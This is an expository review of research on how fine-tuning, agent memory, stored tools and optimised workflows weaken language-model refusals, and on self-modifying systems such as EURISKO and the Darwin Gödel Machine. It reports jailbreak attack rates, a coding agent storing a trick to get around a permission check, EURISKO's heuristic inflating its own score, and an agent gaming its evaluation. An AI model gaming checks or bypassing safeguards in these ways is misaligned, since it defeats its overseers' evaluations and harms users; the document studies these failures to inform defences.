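With adapters, the model kept most of its refusals after 100 examples but far fewer after 5,000. Other abilities declined much less than refusal did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the released model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples when all weights were trainable, which is still a serious loss for a company that only wanted a better assistant. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, lost its refusals in much the same way.

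Choosing the training data more carefully helps only partly. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful training data. Training on the 100 least similar examples gave the model with 256 safety examples an attack success rate of 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for a random 100. Even data that looks safe by this measure does a lot of damage, so protecting the weights directly seems the natural next step.

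### Locating refusal

Before developers can freeze the weights responsible for safety, they have to find them. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this for Llama-2 chat models, which are now several generations old, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss, first on harmful requests paired with refusals and then on ordinary instructions. They classed a weight as safety-critical if the change was large for the refusals and small for the ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights qualified. When the researchers removed them, the attack success rate rose from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

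Other methods protect whole layers. Li and colleagues proposed safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) in 2025, after finding a run of middle layers that let a model tell malicious requests from normal ones. SPPFT masks the gradients of those layers and trains all the others. The protected layers are 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11 to 15 in the smaller Phi-3-mini. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPPFT largely preserved refusal in its developers' tests, whereas full fine-tuning destroyed it. Those tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which plants a hidden trigger in a model.

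The clearest figures in favour of freezing individual weights come from Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They trained a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task, then tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The average attack success rate was 53.8% with no weights frozen, 34.0% with a tenth frozen, 21.4% with three tenths and 18.4% with half.

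However, the choice of which weights to freeze matters a lot. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons important for safety, and in their comparison it did worse than no protection. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 9.3% when every weight was free to change and 54.4% with SN-Tune. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 20.8% and 27.2%. Developers who freeze neurons that seem important for safety therefore still have to test how well the model refuses harmful requests after training.

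### How much training a freeze withstands

Wei and colleagues tested their map of the safety-critical weights by freezing larger and larger shares of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and training the rest on Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
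| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing made a clear difference only with ten training examples, and cutting the rate by more than half required freezing two thirds of the model. Wei and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Their results look much less favorable to freezing than the later ones from Kim and colleagues, but the two groups used different training data and tests, so the figures can't be combined into a common rule for how much to freeze.

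Lee and colleagues studied fine-tuning on customer data that accidentally contains some harmful examples. To decide which layers to freeze, they compared the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that no longer refused harmful requests. They ran both on the same text and inserted the original's hidden state into the copy, one layer at a time. Refusals returned when they did this around the middle of the network, between layers 15 and 17 depending on the run. They then froze layers 0 to 17 (18 of the 32) and fine-tuned the rest on 100 examples.

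The original model's refusal rate was 0.92 to 0.96. After training in which five of the 100 examples were harmful, the rate was 0.74 to 0.92 over three runs with the layers frozen, and 0.00 to 0.10 without the freeze. The frozen model still learned its ordinary task almost as well as an unfrozen one. The position of the frozen layers also mattered, since freezing the 18 highest layers instead left a refusal rate of only 0.02 to 0.06.

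When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, the same freeze preserved a refusal rate of only 0.08 to 0.14, and with 35 it preserved almost nothing. These figures understate the protection that remained at 15, because Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only when the reply contained a recognisable refusal phrase. A separate safety classifier judged 42% to 66% of replies unsafe with the freeze, compared with 82% to 98% without it. Still, a provider who relies on this method needs to know that the data is almost free of harmful examples, and the limit will differ between models. Lee and colleagues also found that deliberate retraining defeated the freeze on all six models they tested.

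A freeze that starts at the bottom of the network is a favourable case for a core made of weights. Nothing beneath layers 0 to 17 changes, so they produce the same hidden state for a given text as before. Their behaviour is therefore closed, as well as their weights. But they lack authority over the output, because the 14 free layers above them can learn to use that hidden state differently. Freezing a band in the middle of the network, as in SPPFT, is weaker still, because the layers below the band can change and the frozen layers may then receive different inputs for the same text. The payment checker had the same problem, because the agent could edit its supplier list.

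### A refusal signal that no longer wins

Guo and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in a model trained on ordinary data. They took the hidden state after each layer and converted it directly into scores for possible next words, a technique known as the logit lens. On harmful requests, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and upper layers after fine-tuning, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended up higher. The model had kept a signal for refusal, but the signal for compliance now outweighed it. Lee and colleagues similarly found that harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart inside models that no longer refused.

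To find where the change happened, Guo and colleagues copied hidden states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position of the first word of the answer. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal. Copying earlier states had less effect, which suggests that much of the change took place in later layers. The 96.9% figure alone is weak evidence of where the change happened, because very little computation follows the final layer, so copying its state reproduces most of the safe model's output wherever the change occurred.

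In the tests with five accidental harmful examples, freezing the 18 highest layers of Llama-3.1-8B preserved almost no refusals. The upper layers stayed the same, but training changed the layers below them, so the frozen layers received different hidden states. Developers also cannot assume that every kind of training does its damage in the same layers.

Refusal was easy to restore in Guo and colleagues' experiments, as expected if the signal survives. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. In the model with 10,000 safety examples, starting each answer with a refusal phrase reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. For a developer who controls the whole process, testing and repairing a model after each round of fine-tuning may therefore be cheaper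 and more reliable than freezing part of it beforehand.

### Whether safety separates from ability

Freezing works best if refusal and other tasks use different weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which its developer had trained to be helpful and harmless, and extracted the main directions of the difference. A direction is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights, and a set of directions spans a subspace. If alignment had its own subspace, a developer could block changes inside it and allow all others.

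They then trained the aligned models on maths problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Neither the maths update nor the harmful update was concentrated in the main alignment directions. Yet keeping only the part of an update that lay along those directions preserved more maths ability and more harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part.

Training on the mixture raised the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5 3B from 0.61 to 0.73, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When Ponkshe and colleagues tried to defend against this by filtering the alignment directions out of such updates, harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment update. The reverse would be more likely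 if alignment and harmful training pushed the same safety-specific weights in opposite directions.

These experiments don't show how much harm purely ordinary data causes, since every mixture contained harmful examples. They also rule out only linear subspaces, and Wei and colleagues isolated individual weights that affected refusal more than ability. But that 3% is what remained after they subtracted the weights that matter for ordinary tasks. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without this subtraction, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Much of what a model needs for refusal, such as understanding the request, is also necessary for everything else. A developer can freeze only the isolated weights, which leaves other ways for training to weaken refusal, or freeze the shared weights too, which makes the model harder to teach.

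### Why training drifts toward sensitive weights

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out and then rejects a simple geometric argument that, if safety did occupy a small subspace, ordinary training should miss that subspace.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses on safety-related prompts, and assume that the original model already has the best possible score. At a maximum the slope is zero, so after a small change *v* in the weights the loss of safety *D* is approximately quadratic:

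*D* ≈ ½ *v*ᵀ *F* *v*

The Fisher information matrix *F* measures how strongly a small move in each direction changes the model's output probabilities on those prompts. Suppose that only *d* of the *n* possible directions have a large effect. A small move in any of the others then barely changes those probabilities.

If fine-tuning on arithmetic changed the weights at random, it would almost never damage refusal. By symmetry, a random direction in *n* dimensions has on average 1/*n* of its squared length along each axis, so the *d* axes to which refusal is sensitive together receive *d*/*n*. With 1,000 sensitive axes in a model of 8 billion weights, that is about one part in eight million.

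Fine-tuning follows a gradient, though, and the gradient turns as the weights move. Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous motion against *g*, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes its curvature. After training for a time *t*, the weights have changed by

*v*(*t*) = −*t* *g* + ½ *t*² *H* *g* + terms of order *t*³

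where *g* and *H* take their values at the starting point. Even if *g* has no component in the sensitive directions, *H* *g* can have one.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Let *x* be an ordinary weight and *y* a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be *x* + *cxy*. The slope in the *y* direction is *cx*, which is zero at the start, so training at first moves only *x*. After training for time *t*, *x* has reached about −*t*, and the slope in the *y* direction is about −*ct*. Training therefore pushes *y* upward at a speed of about *ct*, and *y* grows to about *ct*²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λ*y*², it comes to about λ*c*²*t*⁴/8. Training for twice as long moves *y* about four times as far and does about sixteen times the damage.

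The general argument needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Nearly all the sensitivity in *F* lies in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient starts out almost perpendicular to them.
- The curvature term *H* *g* has a component in these directions of at least size γ, when weighted by their sensitivity.

The distance moved into the sensitive subspace, measured with the same weighting, is then at least about γ*t*²/2. The formula for *D* squares this distance, so the lower bound on the loss of safety grows in proportion to γ²*t*⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the bound by sixteen in the general case too.

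The written proof does not fully establish this result. It uses a quadratic approximation for *D* and subtracts an error that can be as large as a constant times *t*³. For small *t*, that error can exceed the bound, which scales with *t*⁴; at *t* = 0.1, *t*³ is ten times *t*⁴. For large *t*, the approximations become unreliable. The two-weight example avoids the problem only because its damage is exactly quadratic.

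The argument shows why a safe starting direction isn't enough, but it has limited bearing on freezing. A mask that blocked movement along the sensitive directions throughout training would stop this particular drift. In the example, holding *y* at zero prevents all the damage. However, *F* changes as the other weights move, so directions that were harmless at the start may become sensitive later. Springer and colleagues therefore conclude that a defence has to keep updating which directions it protects. Such a defence would not be a fixed core, because what it protects would change during training.

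Their experiments support parts of this account. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, they estimated *F* from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated in every layer. The sample size partly guarantees this, since 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions they used. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far a fine-tuned model has moved along the sensitive directions. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from damaging ones, with one exception. When fine-tuning used adapters, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

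No experiment measured how damage grows over time, so the predicted fourth-power growth remains untested. Springer and colleagues say that the curvature term required too much computation to calculate. The data also don't support calling the damage inevitable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after adapter training on school maths.

Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions but found a different pattern of curvature. They found that safety training made the model *less* sensitive, cutting the largest eigenvalues of *F* roughly 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the sensitivity of one matrix in the last layer 11-fold for refusal, but only 1.2-fold for a science test. If this is right, the sensitive region partly forms during fine-tuning, and a freeze based on the original model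 could miss it.

### Changing coordinates or spreading safety out

Kim and colleagues responded to the problem of entanglement with a method called WSR-Tune. They argue that safety looks scattered because researchers examine the weights one by one, and that a different coordinate system can gather it together. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the inputs that each weight matrix *W* receives.
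2. Find the main directions of those inputs, and use them as the columns of a rotation matrix *U*.
3. Rewrite the weights as *W̃* = *WU*. The layer still computes the same function, because applying *W* to an input *h* gives the same result as applying *W̃* to *U*ᵀ*h*.
4. Use gradients on the safety examples to find the most important entries of *W̃*, freeze the top 10%, and train the rest.

Each original weight is a mixture of many entries of *W̃*, so training can change every number in *W* while the protected combinations stay fixed. An auditor who compared *W* before and after training would see changes throughout and would have to convert both versions to the new coordinates to find the entries that stayed frozen.

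Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths and again averaged the attack success rate over plain requests and jailbreaks. The average was 20.8% when all weights could change and 6.9% with WSR-Tune, while maths accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Two other methods, AsFT and SafeDelta, had slightly lower attack success rates, but their maths accuracy was only about 20%. WSR-Tune thus offers a good compromise between safety and learning.

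The contribution of the new coordinates is less clear. When Kim and colleagues froze important weights in the original coordinates, the attack success rate already fell to 9.2%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 40.4%. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from ordinary freezing with a well-chosen mask. The rotation mattered more on the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where freezing a tenth of the weights gave an attack success rate of 34.0% in the old coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones. On newer models such as Gemma-2-9B, the maths training did little harm, and WSR-Tune lowered the rate only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

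WSR-Tune also computes its coordinates once, before fine-tuning. As the free weights change, later layers receive different inputs, and the directions that mattered for refusal at the start may matter less. The method guarantees that certain combinations of weights stay fixed, but it does not guarantee a minimum refusal rate.

Other researchers prefer making safety harder to remove over isolating it in one part of the network. Guo and colleagues call for training methods that "distribute safety constraints more deeply" in the network, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested making safety-critical regions difficult to isolate. Two earlier methods mentioned by Lee and colleagues take a similar approach. Representation Noising removes harmful representations across all layers, and TAR builds safeguards that can survive hundreds of steps of further training. A network protected in this way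 has no distinct part that a developer could freeze and inspect. Its safety depends on how much retraining it can withstand, which the developer has to measure again after each round.

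## Frozen weights with changing memory, tools and workflows

A developer can avoid the damage that retraining does to refusals by never retraining. Many agents keep the weights that the developer tested and improve only through changes to their memory, tools and workflows. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) calls this a non-parametric loop. The safety training is then closed in the sense that the weights are not modified, but whether the agent's behaviour stays closed depends on what the harness feeds to the model.

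### The same function at different points

For an agent with a memory, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give a formula that, in the notation used earlier, reads

*y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

Here *x* is the new task, *M* is the store of past experience, and *M*(*x*) is the handful of entries the harness retrieves because they resemble the task. The brackets mean the harness joins the two into one context. After each task, the harness summarizes what happened in a short note and adds it to *M*. If a user makes the same request a month later, the model applies the same function to a different input. A safety test with an empty memory covers only the case where the context is *x* alone.

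New tools reach the model in a similar way, since the harness puts their descriptions and results into the context. But a tool's code runs outside the model, so a fault in it can cause harm in which the weights played no part. If a workflow has the model write three drafts and then choose one, the final answer is *f*<sub>θ</sub>([*s*; *y*<sub>1</sub>; *y*<sub>2</sub>; *y*<sub>3</sub>]), where *s* is the instruction to choose and the *y* terms are the drafts. The weights are the same as in a single call, but the system computes a different function, much as HashSet's addAll method gave different results, without being edited, once a subclass overrode add.

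*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory filter tuned to task performance favours notes from completed tasks and gradually drops notes about safety. Later versions of the agent have "no record that the constraint ever existed".

### A coding agent that refused less

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-improvement that has harmful results nobody intended. In some of their experiments, models trained on data they had generated themselves. Those models also became less safe, but their weights changed, so the results belong with the damage from fine-tuning. The experiments described here did not change any weights.

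One of them used SE-Agent, a coding agent, with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. Shao and colleagues then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, first with a one-line system prompt and then with the strategies and memories in the context. The refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other 25% of cases with the strategies and memories, the model neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

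Apart from the difference in memories, the second prompt was also much longer than the first, and it encouraged the model to use the strategies "to help you complete the current task". Shao and colleagues did not test an equally long prompt without the experience, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the content of the memories caused the damage.

Zhao and colleagues ran that control on other agents. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, and the harness retrieved three entries at each step. On BrowserART, a test of harmful browser tasks, the attack success rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in all seven models. For five of the models, they also replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 37% without experience, 51% with it and 38% with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's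 rates were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the experience therefore matters, at least in these agents.

When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned unsafe, they found that most of the retrieved notes described how to carry out steps and contained no guidance on when to stop. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe. Better formatting also explains part of the increase in unsafe cases. In 39% of Claude's newly unsafe household cases, the experience had mainly corrected the format of the output, so the model could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed.

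By contrast, when agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored their refusals in memory, they behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests.

### Refunds and a gunshot wound

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The context for each case included six past interactions, three successful and three failed, and the success rate of every available action. They used the prompt format of AgentNet, a system in which agents store and retrieve past attempts.

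In the customer service example, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2%. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent refunded their latest order. In a medical example, the records showed a 99% success rate for reassurance and 1% for advice to go to the emergency room. Gemini-2.5-Pro advised a user who had been shot in the chest to rest, breathe steadily and drink plenty of water.

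None of the seven models gave an unsafe response when the memory was empty. With the records in place, 71.8% of responses were unsafe on average, though the models differed widely. In a run that human annotators also checked, the judging model labeled 14 of 40 responses from GPT-5 as unsafe and 39 of 40 from Gemini-2.5-Pro.

These cases are a stress test and don't estimate how often real agents go wrong. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, and the prompts for the refund and medical cases defined success as a user satisfaction score of at least 90. An agent that refunds everybody is therefore following its instructions, even though it serves the company badly. The experiment does establish that a few hundred words of biased records can override the judgement that a model with the same weights shows without them.

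In a more natural version, a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated its own memory over 100 rounds with a simulated customer. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then collapsed shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent would have passed a safety test at round 50. How the ratings arose is unclear, because the scoring instructions printed with the experiment are for the sale of a drone, and a seller can get high marks under them only by lying about it.

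### Tools that outlive their first task

Agents that write their own tools usually save them for later use. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% to 76%. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was itself flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a check that the second task required.

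A correct tool can become dangerous when an agent reuses it. At a user's request, an agent running on GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that makes one directory identical to another, which includes deleting surplus files. Later, a user wanted to update a single settings file on a production system. The agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other configuration file there. In Meyer's terms, the tool still met its postcondition, but nobody had written down the precondition that the caller must want an exact copy.

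The reverse can also happen. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes test pairs in which an agent first learns an unsafe procedure under an innocent label such as "monitoring", then retrieves it during a harmless monitoring task because the label matches.

Agents can also adopt tools from strangers. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to package them as tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time. But the models had instructions to read mainly the project's description and use the code only for reference, so the low refusal rate partly reflects their following those instructions.

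### A workflow that prefers the fullest answer

AFlow searches for better workflows by trying variations and keeping those that score well. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The workflow began as a single model call and ended as three independent drafts followed by a selection step. HumanEval accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On RedCode-Gen, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

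Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, and simple arithmetic accounts for much of the effect. If each draft refused independently with probability 0.363, and the selection step always preferred code to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three drafts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Drafts written for the same request are far from independent, so the match may be partly luck. In the selection step, the model also chose among pieces of harmful code. When the model was asked for a program that sends spam from hijacked computers, two drafts only printed a message about contacting the control server and one connected to it. The model selected the working one as the most faithful to the request.

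When the same model used AgentNet's memory instead of the new workflow, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The two starting rates differ by ten percentage points even though the weights and requests were identical, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up alone affects refusal rates.

### How much a warning restores

The simplest countermeasure is to add a written instruction. Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as references, not rules. In the workflow's selection step, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe solutions. The table gives the results in percent.

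| What changed around the model | Measure | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled coding strategies | Refusal rate | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Distilled coding strategies | Attack success rate | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Records of past actions | Unsafe responses | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Optimised workflow | Refusal rate | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Optimised workflow | Attack success rate | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

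The warnings recovered between a fifth and two fifths of what the agents had lost. With the memory warning, the coding agent still solved 60% of its software problems. A larger gain came from prompting Qwen3-235B to assess a project's safety before packaging it, which raised its refusal rate for the doctored GitHub projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each tool before storing it and having a model check it again at each reuse, but they did not test this.

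### Newer models and planted memories

In February 2026 the same laboratory repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the 40 memory cases, so a frozen model can resist biased records of this kind. With memory, the other ten models gave unsafe responses in 90% or 100% of customer service cases, though nearly all had given none without it. In sales, the same ten were unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so only the increase above that level can come from the records. Each domain has just ten cases, so a single answer moves a rate by ten points.

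Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance to bad memories did not carry over to tools. It reused a stored tool unsafely in 40% of the 25 tool cases, and rates across the whole group ranged from 24% to 56%. Liu and colleagues compare these figures with a rate of zero before self-evolution, but an agent with no stored tools can't score above zero, because the measure counts only unsafe reuse of a stored tool.

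Warnings had inconsistent effects on the newer models. A warning about memory cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe behavior from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and two other models became less safe in sales. A reminder that outside code may be dangerous cut the share of malicious projects that Gemini-3-Pro adopted from 95.0% to 2.7%, but Kimi-K2 still adopted 86.8%. An operator can't assume that a warning that works for one frozen model will work for another.

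Liu and colleagues also let OpenClaw agents, which could rewrite their own memory and settings, interact for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They tested the agents' resistance to hidden malicious instructions before and after, and concluded that this kind of interaction may not reduce safety.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that contain errors from the start. It mixed misleading entries with correct ones for 108 questions and 83 tool-using tasks. Each case ran for three rounds, and the agent's answers went back into its memory. On the questions, Qwen3-235B followed the misleading advice 77% of the time in both the first and third rounds, so the planted entries had their effect immediately. On the tool-using tasks, the rate rose from 75% to 90% when a simulated user rewarded risky shortcuts. Giving the model safety instructions and a tool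 for correcting its memory cut the first-round rate to 20% on questions, but only to 70% on tool-using tasks.

Almost all these figures rely on a language model to judge what is unsafe. The checks against human judgement are encouraging but small. Shao and colleagues found at most two disagreements per model in the 40 memory cases, and good but imperfect agreement on the tool cases. Xie and colleagues report 96.2% accuracy for their judge on 50 labelled responses, but no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. The models are also ageing, since the newest that Liu and colleagues tested came out before February 2026. The direction of the effect is well supported, because Zhao and colleagues found it with different agents and tests, but its size in any particular product is unknown until someone measures it.

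### What the frozen weights still provide

An operator who keeps the weights fixed and logs every context can rerun any decision, though random sampling and small numerical differences between machines may change the result. To find what caused an answer, the operator can remove memory entries one at a time, repeat the call and see whose removal changes the answer. After fine-tuning, there is no comparable list of items to remove.

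Frozen weights also allow a reset. If the operator deletes the memory, *M*(*x*) is empty and the model returns to the state the developer tested. SE-Agent's refusal rate would return to 99.4%, but it would solve 46% of its software problems instead of 60%. Shao and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's whole state and marking those that passed a safety check, so an operator can go back to a recent good version without losing everything.

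Deleting only the harmful part is harder. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, stores the trick as a skill and reuses it in later workflows. Deleting the original note about the trick leaves the skill and the workflows in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed several hundred papers and found little evidence on repairing such derived skills and workflows. They point out that an attacker needs only one working path, while a repair has to cover every place where the harmful influence could become active again.

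Restoring a complete earlier version avoids this search if the operator knows when the trouble began and the saved version includes tools and workflows as well as notes. The restore changes only the agent's own files. It does not reverse refunds already paid, or remove the behaviour from another agent that has copied the skill or a new model that a developer has trained on the logs.

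## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can write to its own harness can change any safety check stored there, so its designers have to decide which parts it shouldn't be able to change. Designers faced this choice long before language models existed.

### EURISKO's protected level

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 as a program to make discoveries in many fields. It worked with heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, try that". His earlier program AM had used hand-written heuristics to find mathematical concepts, but it ran out of discoveries because it could not invent new heuristics. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the new program stored each heuristic as a concept, just as it stored prime numbers or spaceships. Heuristics could therefore examine, alter and create other heuristics, and Lenat made no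 distinction between rules and rules about rules.

One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to another heuristic, replacing "and" with "or" in one of that heuristic's conditions. The new version was useless, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions.

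EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, whose players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleet won in 1981, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a different fleet. EURISKO won largely by exploiting loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, which left enough crew after the first hit.

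The same kind of search found a loophole in EURISKO itself. The program gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, depending on how useful it had been, and one new heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat found that after other heuristics made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set up a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, to stop heuristics from tampering with their own evaluation. He did not list what it contained.

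Protected scoring would not have stopped every accident. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. The program normally deleted heuristics as part of its work, so it could have followed this rule without tampering with anything. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

Lenat left most of EURISKO open to change. He stored its control loop as editable concepts so that the program could improve it, but its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Its changes to ordinary functions worked only where he had divided the code into small labelled pieces, each with a known purpose, format and typical running time. New heuristics were also mostly useless until he cut the average piece of code in a heuristic from 60 lines to 3. The program could usefully change the parts that Lenat had prepared for change,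 much as the open/closed principle recommends.

EURISKO could revise even the user's control over it. It treated a user's request as a high-priority task, and it responded quickly to interruptions only because some of its rules required it to be courteous. Lenat's supervision was a stronger control. While the program designed fleets, he read its results about every twelve hours and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. He credited the first victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. According to the online forum LessWrong, the code remained unpublished until Lenat's death in 2023, so for forty years other researchers could not rerun it to check his account.

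### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Lenat found that random changes to a large program usually break it. A language model can edit such a program deliberately, which makes it practical for an agent to rewrite its own harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial. The Darwin version tests each change instead.

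It begins with one simple coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It selects a parent from the archive, a collection of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and those that already have many children are less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
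2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to a further 140.
5. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

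The parent also stays in the archive unchanged, so variants accumulate, as they do when programmers copy a module and edit the copy, but here the variants are useful. With its ordinary selection rule, the system improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but it reached only 39.7% when it always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a purely greedy search would have passed over them.

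This took 80 rounds and about two weeks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were in the harness and carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

An agent could edit its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the archive's rules, the selection of parents or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept the search process fixed mainly to save money, because they thought evolving it too might need exponentially more computation. For safety, they relied on sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code), time limits and monitoring by the researchers. They also suggested that later designers might add an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt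 the rest.

Each child agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to preserve the ability to edit code, but nothing in the test required it to keep refusing harmful requests. The agents learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. A workflow of this kind removed most of the refusals in Shao and colleagues' AFlow experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could have suffered a similar loss without lowering their scores, which measured only coding. In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by gaming the check instead of solving the problem it was meant to measure.

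### An editable improvement procedure

In the second step of this loop, a model follows a fixed prompt, written by the researchers, to study an agent's code and logs and plan one improvement to the agent's coding ability. Agents can't change this prompt, but they can still become better at improving themselves, because self-modification is a coding task and they are learning to code. Getting better at a task in another field, such as judging research papers, does not by itself make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

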